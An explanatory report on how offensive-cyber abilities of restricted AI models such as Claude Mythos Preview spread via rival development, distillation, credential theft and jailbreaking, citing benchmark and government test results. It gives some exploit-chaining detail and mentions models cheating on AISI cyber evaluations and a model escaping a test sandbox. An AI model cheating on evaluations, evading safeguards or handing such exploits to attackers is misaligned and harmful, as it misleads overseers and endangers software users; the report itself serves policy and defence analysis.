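# How restricted cyber-capable AI models can spread: rival developers, foreign states, theft and jailbreaking

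## What was restricted in April 2026, and how such capabilities can spread

A restricted AI model is one that its developer keeps control of and offers only to organisations it has vetted. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted its most capable language model, Claude Mythos Preview, in this way, largely because of how well it could find weaknesses in software and write the code to attack them. The restriction covered only that model, so the same ability could still spread. Other companies could develop it themselves or copy it, thieves could steal it, and users might find ways to get it from later models open to the public. How much time a developer gains by holding a model back, and who gets to use that time, depends on how quickly any of this happens.

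The developer is primarily holding back a file of weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training a language model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its service and receive answers. The developer can therefore turn customers away and apply safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, banning accounts, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block the dangerous ones. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

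### Flaws, exploits and chains

Almost all software contains errors, and some of them let an outsider do things the designers meant to prevent. Finding one means reading the code, guessing where its assumptions might fail and testing the guess on the running program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and common in firewalls. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of numbered bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. It also mishandled the list: if one report both closed the only gap and opened a new one, the program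 wrote through an empty pointer and the machine crashed. This required the stretch to start both below the gap and above everything received so far, which was possible only because the counters are 32 bits long and wrap around. A start about two billion away from the real range passed both comparisons.

Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day while the people who could fix it do not know about it. An exploit is the code or method that uses a flaw to attack a system, and developing one is often harder than finding the flaw. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. The flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to build a working exploit for it.

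Defences come in layers, so an attacker usually needs several flaws at once. The Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, places its code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who has found a way to write to that memory doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that leaks the memory's contents reveals those positions, and the attacker can then alter the record of what a user may do. Combining flaws in this way is called chaining. In one Linux chain, Mythos Preview used one flaw to defeat the randomisation, another to read an important data structure, and a third to write into memory the kernel had already released. It had first arranged for the right object to be where the write would land. The chain gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen such chains, each using two to four flaws.

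Defenders need the same skills, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and writing the exploit is often the only way to learn how serious it is. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw looked harmless from the source code alone, because standard protections should have stopped any attack. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that none of them applied at that spot. Published fixes also help attackers, since a fix points to the error it corrects and many machines go without it for weeks or months. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for these succeeded. One of the more complex exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

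### What Mythos Preview did in tests

The most widely repeated figure came from tests on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147 but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Its system card describes a test of 250 trials, five on each of 50 categories of crash, in which the model had to run code that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The card also gives two reasons to be careful with the figure. The test ran on the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally confines it, so a success was not enough to break into someone's computer. Almost every successful run also used the same two flaws, so the figure shows how reliably the model could exploit them but little about how many different flaws it could exploit. With those two flaws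 removed, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

Who could use such a model depends as much on the skill and money required as on its success rate. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for a way to take over a system remotely and found a complete exploit the next morning. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger from outside, but the model could not get past the kernel's defences to exploit any of them remotely. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an account on the machine.

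All of this is the developer's own account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the main outside check. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out a full attack. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which is about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Nobody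 was defending either range, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model, which improved on that result. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

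Critics doubted how much of this was new. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown its best results without the rate of false alarms. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published finds with smaller, public models. Anthropic has since supplied part of the missing data in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. This is still not the raw error rate, because in the procedure Carlini and colleagues describe, a second run of the model screens the findings before people see them. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck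 compared severity ratings for flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that the model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Aisle's replication is more consistent with Anthropic's account than it first appears. Carlini and colleagues themselves call the public models of the time extremely competent at finding flaws but much weaker at writing exploits. Anthropic's April restriction mainly concerned exploit writing, where the gap between the public and restricted models was large, at two exploits against 181 on the same browser.

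### Project Glasswing and the head start

In March the magazine *Fortune* reported that the model existed, after a draft Anthropic blog post became public by mistake, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its* unreleased model. Anthropic's formal announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), set up a programme of the same name to let defenders use the model first. The launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

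Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was voluntary. According to the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it. Anthropic said it lacked safeguards good enough for a public release, and added in May that no other company had them either. It relied instead on vetting the partners who received access. Classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but blocked nothing, since a classifier strict enough to stop an attacker from writing exploits would also have stopped the partners. As a result, anyone who obtains a partner's access can use the model with little to block misuse.

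Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected other developers to have similar models soon. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios for *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other developers would release models with similar powers within 6 to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027. A source also told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a comparable model for a small group of companies. By 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, the company expected many rivals to have such models within 6 to 12 months. The UK institute's measurements were consistent with this. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's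 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, and finding flaws has proved faster than fixing them. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and other critical software. Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself, and by then it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that by October the scans had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put Anthropic's total at 37,966 findings, of which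 the company had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had come since September.

The figure of 217 understates what the programme achieved, mainly because the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported itself. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without appearing in it, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. The record is also unreliable for the flaws it does cover, since Garrity noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202. The months since April seem to have mostly helped organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it, while volunteer projects have a backlog of flaws to fix. Schools, hospitals and utilities outside the programme,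 which Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* singles out, must wait for others' patches and then install them, and they often run old systems for which no patch exists.

### Four routes by which the capability spreads

Just Security's analysis argues against relying on restriction because it "only buys time". The routes around restriction differ in what the recipient ends up with, which determines whether anyone can take the capability back.

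The most straightforward way such capabilities can spread is independent development. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every leading developer is pursuing. Anthropic did not train it specifically for such attacks, so there is no special method to keep secret, and a rival's model that is good enough at programming will probably be able to write exploits too. Anthropic would have no control over that model's weights. If the rival keeps them closed, it can still vet its customers, add safeguards or withdraw the model, and its government can press it to do so. If it publishes them, no one can track or recall all the copies, and users can remove any safeguards trained into the model.

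Copying a model through its outputs, which engineers call distillation, is cheaper. The copier puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, though the copier never has access to the original weights. The original developer can detect and close the accounts used, but the copier keeps the answers already collected and the model trained on them. Restricting a model to vetted organisations makes distillation harder, because few accounts can reach it. Just Security expects that to slow copying but not prevent it.

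A thief can steal either access to a model or its weights. A thief can get access by using a partner's or supplier's credentials, as at least one group did to reach Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor. Anthropic can cancel that access, but the thief keeps any exploits written in the meantime. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely, where Anthropic cannot monitor or ban them. Expanding a programme such as Glasswing gives more defenders access but also creates more places to steal it from, which may be why Anthropic made the June entrants meet security requirements first.

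Jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, became a route once Anthropic offered a public version. The successor to Mythos Preview came in two configurations of one underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the version for trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 as the version for everyone, with added safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are divided in the same way. Only the safeguards prevent ordinary customers of the public version from using the restricted abilities. A jailbreaker does not get the model's weights, and the method works only until the developer notices. The developer can then retrain the classifier, ban the account or take the whole model offline, so this route is the easiest to close. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, still does more damage than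 one that works for a single narrow task, because it can spread from user to user before the developer fixes the fault. It can also be used for distillation, in which another model is trained on answers that the safeguards should have blocked. That model continues to work after the fix.

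## Forrester's warning and what rival developers did

Anthropic's decision could delay the spread of these abilities only if other developers held back too, and the research and advisory firm Forrester doubted that they would. In *The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet*, a blog post from soon after the April announcement, Forrester warned that competitors, both "domestic and international", "may not be so willing to pump the brakes" on a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop and train. Forrester gave the warning one sentence in a long post and didn't name a company or cite anything about a company's plans. The warning therefore depends entirely on a commercial argument that the post doesn't spell out.

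The argument is that developers are in a race. A developer pays to train a model up front and recovers the money by selling access. Customers pay most for a model that is ahead of the alternatives, and that lead may last only months, so a developer that withholds its model gives up some of its most profitable time. If two developers have equally dangerous models and both wait, defenders get time to fix their software. But if only one waits, it loses customers to the other, and attackers may get the capability anyway. Each developer therefore has a reason to sell regardless of what the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone waited.

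The pressure is weaker on a developer with a clear lead. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Anthropic had little to lose by holding back its model as long as the model outperformed the competition. On this view, restraint should become harder as rivals catch up. The argument leaves out two possibilities that mattered by June. A developer can sell a model with its most dangerous abilities blocked and still earn most of the revenue, and a government can ask a developer to wait.

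Forrester's post also predicted that, over the following 6 to 18 months, states would switch from hoarding zero-days to racing to use them, either to steal data or to gain a foothold for later. States have spent decades collecting zero-days to use when it matters most, but the collection keeps its value only while nobody else finds the same flaws, and Forrester expected Mythos to end that. Defenders' use of Mythos Preview would be enough to trigger the switch, whatever rival developers do. The forecast probably overstates the speed, because a hoarded flaw becomes useless only once someone finds that particular flaw and the owners of the affected machines install a fix, and fixing has been slow. Forrester gave no example of a state that had changed its behaviour.

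The warning about competitors is easier to check. It has two parts, that rivals would soon have the capability and that they would be less careful with it.

### How soon OpenAI caught up

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was seeing "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Security researchers also expected others to catch up quickly. Charlie Eriksen of the firm Aikido Security thought it naive to assume that others couldn't soon get similar results, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported three days after the announcement. The two companies' releases over the next three months came in this order:

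| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic had chosen |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| About 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards; verified defenders, with fewer |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
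| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); vetted organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | A small group of partners known to the US government |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber came a week after Mythos Preview and was less capable. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a version of an existing model, trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI presented it as preparation for stronger models over the following months.

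GPT-5.5 was the first serious rival. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute said that the model had completed "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to rank the two models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles. Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, only four weeks after it began.

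Later tests showed a wider gap between the two models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the same range, half as many successes as the newer version of Mythos Preview, which was also the only model to finish "Cooling Tower". The institute also tried to measure the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete 80% of the time. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute lifted the limit. By then the tasks were too easy to show how far apart the two models were.

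*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most careful attempt to measure the gap. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and drew a trend line through the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line and GPT-5.5 about three, though their 90% confidence intervals overlap (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months). Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked equal in the spring. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Models were also already scoring close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which left little room for a better model to stand out. Newer and harder tests of exploit writing, the skill that had worried Anthropic most, showed a clear difference.

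By these estimates, OpenAI was about four months of ordinary progress behind, and its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came two months after GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as many tokens. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and scores a model on how far it gets towards running its own code. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

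Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, was less impressed by the advance. It worked with OpenAI and tested Sol without the safeguards that customers would face. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates Sol only slightly above GPT-5.5. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, Sol succeeded at least once in 7 of 11 scenarios and in 28% of all attempts. Epoch AI lists 29.2% on that benchmark for Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, and 36.7% for its June successor, Mythos 5, which would put Sol about level with the first and behind the second.

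Irregular also gave Sol 197 challenges on current commercial and open-source products with their normal defences running, and Sol solved 19. In one test, the model had to break out of a sandbox. It searched the product's public code, found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, and guessed that the fix closed a security hole still open in the installed version. It had a working attack within five hours of the fix, while users had to wait four days for a release that included the fix. An attacker with an unrestricted model of this kind would have had most of those four days to use the flaw.

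Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated in April that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to release a similar model. The estimate was doubtful from the start, because Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising such a model the day he gave it. OpenAI took about two weeks to release a model that did nearly as well as Anthropic's on the simulated network attack. By its own ExploitBench figures, it took less than twelve weeks to match Anthropic's model on exploit writing.

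The evidence that other American developers had caught up is much weaker. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, according to the companies' own safety reports, which Epoch AI includes in its comparison. Gemini 3 Pro is older than Mythos Preview, so its score is a poor guide to what Google could do later in 2026. Forrester was right that a rival would soon have the capability, but OpenAI is the only American rival that has demonstrated it on these tests.

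### Whether OpenAI was less careful

OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February, when only a small circle of people knew about Mythos. The timing is good evidence that OpenAI did not take precautions only because Anthropic had. Security workers who joined the programme and proved their identity had fewer requests refused. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that a user uploaded a photo of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processed. In April OpenAI set out to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers and required a separate application for the most permissive model.

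By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered help with detecting and repairing the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote a working exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live address and checked that it worked by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) notes that it still blocks tasks such as stealing credentials and writing malware.

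Anthropic gave its model to very few organisations and blocked none of their requests, while OpenAI admitted far more people but limited what the model would do for each group. The OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the wider access in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), saying that nobody in cybersecurity should be "picking winners and losers". He had a point, since Anthropic's programme did little for volunteer projects, schools and hospitals. Nolan quotes a similar worry from Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who was struck by how much depended on a few private companies that the public cannot hold to account.

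Wider access also carries risks. With an identity check, OpenAI knows whom to ban or report, but not what the person intends. A criminal might pass the check with a genuine document, or take over the account of someone who has passed it. OpenAI seems to have recognized the risk of account takeovers, because from 1 June it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. It also warned that it might limit these models for customers whose requests it could not store and inspect.

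The better evidence for Forrester's second claim is that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April, almost seven weeks before Anthropic sold a public version of Mythos. Earlier in April, OpenAI had said that its existing kind of safeguards was sufficient for its current models and would probably be sufficient for stronger ones. Anthropic took the opposite view in May, saying that no company had safeguards good enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. Sceptics observed that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. That is some reassurance about GPT-5.5 but less about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits and the public could use it only with safeguards.

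The US government slowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in June that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, that it wanted to sell the model widely within weeks, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also had its own reasons for a phased release, mainly that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model. It had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In higher-risk cases, a classifier could pause an answer while a larger model checked the conversation, and OpenAI would withhold the answer if that model flagged it as harmful. OpenAI still seems to have cared about misuse, but it clearly wanted to sell the model widely sooner than the government wanted, as one would expect from the commercial argument.

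OpenAI's record is also the only good test of the claim among American developers. Meta's Muse Spark scored zero on long attacks, so its release doesn't show how Meta would handle a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Judging xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would require a test showing that one of its models could do what Mythos Preview did, and a record of who could use that model and with what safeguards. Forrester's "international" competitors include Chinese developers that publish their models' weights and so can't vet the users of those models.

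### The charge of fear-based marketing

In a podcast interview, Altman called Anthropic's limited release "fear-based marketing" and argued that it gave the company an excuse to keep its technology and power to itself, according to Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. Urwin points out that OpenAI was doing the same by giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to only a few organisations. The technology site Neowin described OpenAI's approach as the opposite of Anthropic's, because its programme was open to thousands. Both descriptions are partly right, since OpenAI's programme was broad but the company kept its most permissive models for a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI had itself delayed the full release of an early language model, GPT-2, in 2019 over fears of misuse.

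Some facts support Altman. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of the model generally available, so the restriction did not cancel a planned launch. The publicity was also valuable. And some of the model's results were modest. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI reports that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

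Epoch AI also looked at the flaws that 21 large organisations published. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These increases may support Anthropic less strongly than they appear to, because its partners also had the company's usage credits to spend on searching. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

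Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits is much harder to dismiss as marketing, since several independent tests put the model well ahead of earlier ones. Altman's charge is probably fair about how Anthropic presented its decision, and perhaps about its claims about finding flaws. But it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger, and OpenAI's own restrictions suggest that OpenAI took a similar danger seriously.

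### Anthropic's own release

Anthropic faced commercial pressure too. On 9 June, two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, it began selling Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) said it "was never going to happen" that a leading developer about to sell shares to the public would keep its best model to itself indefinitely.

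Forrester's comment is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Still, Anthropic moved notably fast, saying in May that adequate safeguards did not exist anywhere and judging its own good enough within weeks. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since April, and according to the race argument, a leader finds it harder to wait once a rival is close. The timing fits that argument, but it isn't enough to tell whether competition or better safeguards led to Anthropic's decision.

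In August, Anthropic was withholding an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plan to release the model, but it was not slowing its development work in general. Withholding Model 2 probably cost Anthropic less than withholding Mythos for good would have, because by then it had Fable 5 to sell.

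## How many months open-weight models trail: the UK and US tests

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Once one of those models is as good at attacking software as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's vetting of its customers will stop mattering. The capability lag is how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed-weight model's ability. It is roughly how long organisations with access to the best closed-weight models have to fix their software before attackers can get the same ability without safeguards.

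The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for cyberattacks in particular. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### How AISI measures the lag

AISI gives open-weight and closed-weight models the same tests, matches each open-weight model with a leading closed-weight model that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases. It uses two kinds of test because a model that can break into one program can't necessarily take over a network.

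The narrow tasks each test a single skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. In July it used 70 of the full suite's 96 tasks so that it could compare the new models with older ones. Of these, 18 suit someone technical with little security background, such as a data analyst, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in security, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

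The second test is "The Last Ones", the simulated company network from the institute's April tests, which has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit for an attempt at a narrow task. AISI scores the model by the average number of the 32 steps it completes per run. This score can distinguish between models even when none of them completes every step.

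Long attacks are harder than results on narrow tasks suggest. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested leading AI agents on 1,148 automatically built cyber ranges. Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the rest of the attack. An open-weight model could therefore be close behind on narrow tasks but much further behind on a range.

### The July results

AISI found this pattern in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and which was then the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. At all four levels of difficulty on the narrow tasks, it did about as well as the leading models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones" it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, a little under seven months before GLM-5.2.

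On the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long task. If the problem was the length of the task, the lag could end sooner, because users can sometimes help a model through long tasks with better agent software, which gives the model tools and keeps track of its work.

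DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the July comparison, fits the estimate of 4 to 7 months less well. On the narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months. The estimate describes the best open-weight model of the time, which is the one that matters for defenders because an attacker can choose which model to download.

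The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the same DeepSeek model in the spring and put it about eight months behind. CAISI borrows its method from school testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

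p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI estimates all the abilities together and puts them on a scale where a 200-point lead means three times the odds. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving any given task. V4-Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

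CAISI's figure is longer partly because it covers a broader range of skills, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On its set of 285 hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the ones that DeepSeek reported itself, its model looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its own benchmarks before seeing any results, and some of them were never public, so a developer would have found it harder to train for them.

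Earlier American results support AISI's longer estimate for 2025. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws. The model scored 50.5%, while Claude Opus 4, then six months old, scored 66.7%. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the gap in general abilities at four to eight months.

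Open-weight models may have shortened their lag by several months without narrowing the gap in ability, because closed-weight models may also be improving faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, a model 6 to 10 months behind can handle tasks roughly 40% to 60% as long as the best model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks roughly 35% to 55% as long. The two estimates of doubling times cover overlapping periods, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from better measurement.

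### Where the measurement could be wrong

AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. An attacker with the weights can also train the model further on hacking tasks, remove its refusals or build agent software that works around its weaknesses. This would make the real lag shorter than the measured one.

The limit on tokens probably has the opposite effect, because it holds back the newest closed-weight models most and so makes the others look closer than they are. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. Newer models generally scored higher when given more tokens, and they solved harder tasks. AISI checked for this distortion by running its full set of 96 tasks with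 50 million tokens each. Every open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight one, so the narrow-task result is fairly solid. On the range, AISI expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

Measuring the lag between release dates is also coarse. Leading models come out every few months, so an open-weight model slightly better than Opus 4.6 would still count as four months behind until it matched the next big release. AISI measures the gap just after a strong open-weight model has appeared, when the gap is smallest. The gap then grows with every new closed-weight model until the next strong open-weight model arrives.

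AISI acknowledges that the range result is weaker evidence than the narrow-task result, because it has only a few ranges. If one model happens to get stuck on a single step, the estimated lag can change by months. About a week after publishing the estimate, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating could raise a model's score without any gain in skill, but it would distort the estimated lag only if open-weight and closed-weight models cheated to different degrees.

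The lack of defenders on "The Last Ones" mostly affects how far the results apply to real attacks. It could also affect the lag if, for instance, closed-weight models were better at staying hidden, but the range can't test that.

The main limit of the July estimate is that it compared open-weight models with closed-weight ones from February and earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI warned that the estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat those advances. If developers could copy a large jump as quickly as the smaller ones before it, adding 4 to 7 months to Mythos Preview's April announcement suggests that open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

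### What the models cost to run

The open-weight models were cheaper, though the difference varied widely. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

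DeepSeek's figures are probably so low because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and developers charge less for text that their servers have already processed. According to CAISI, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new text in May but less than 1.5 cents per million for repeated text.
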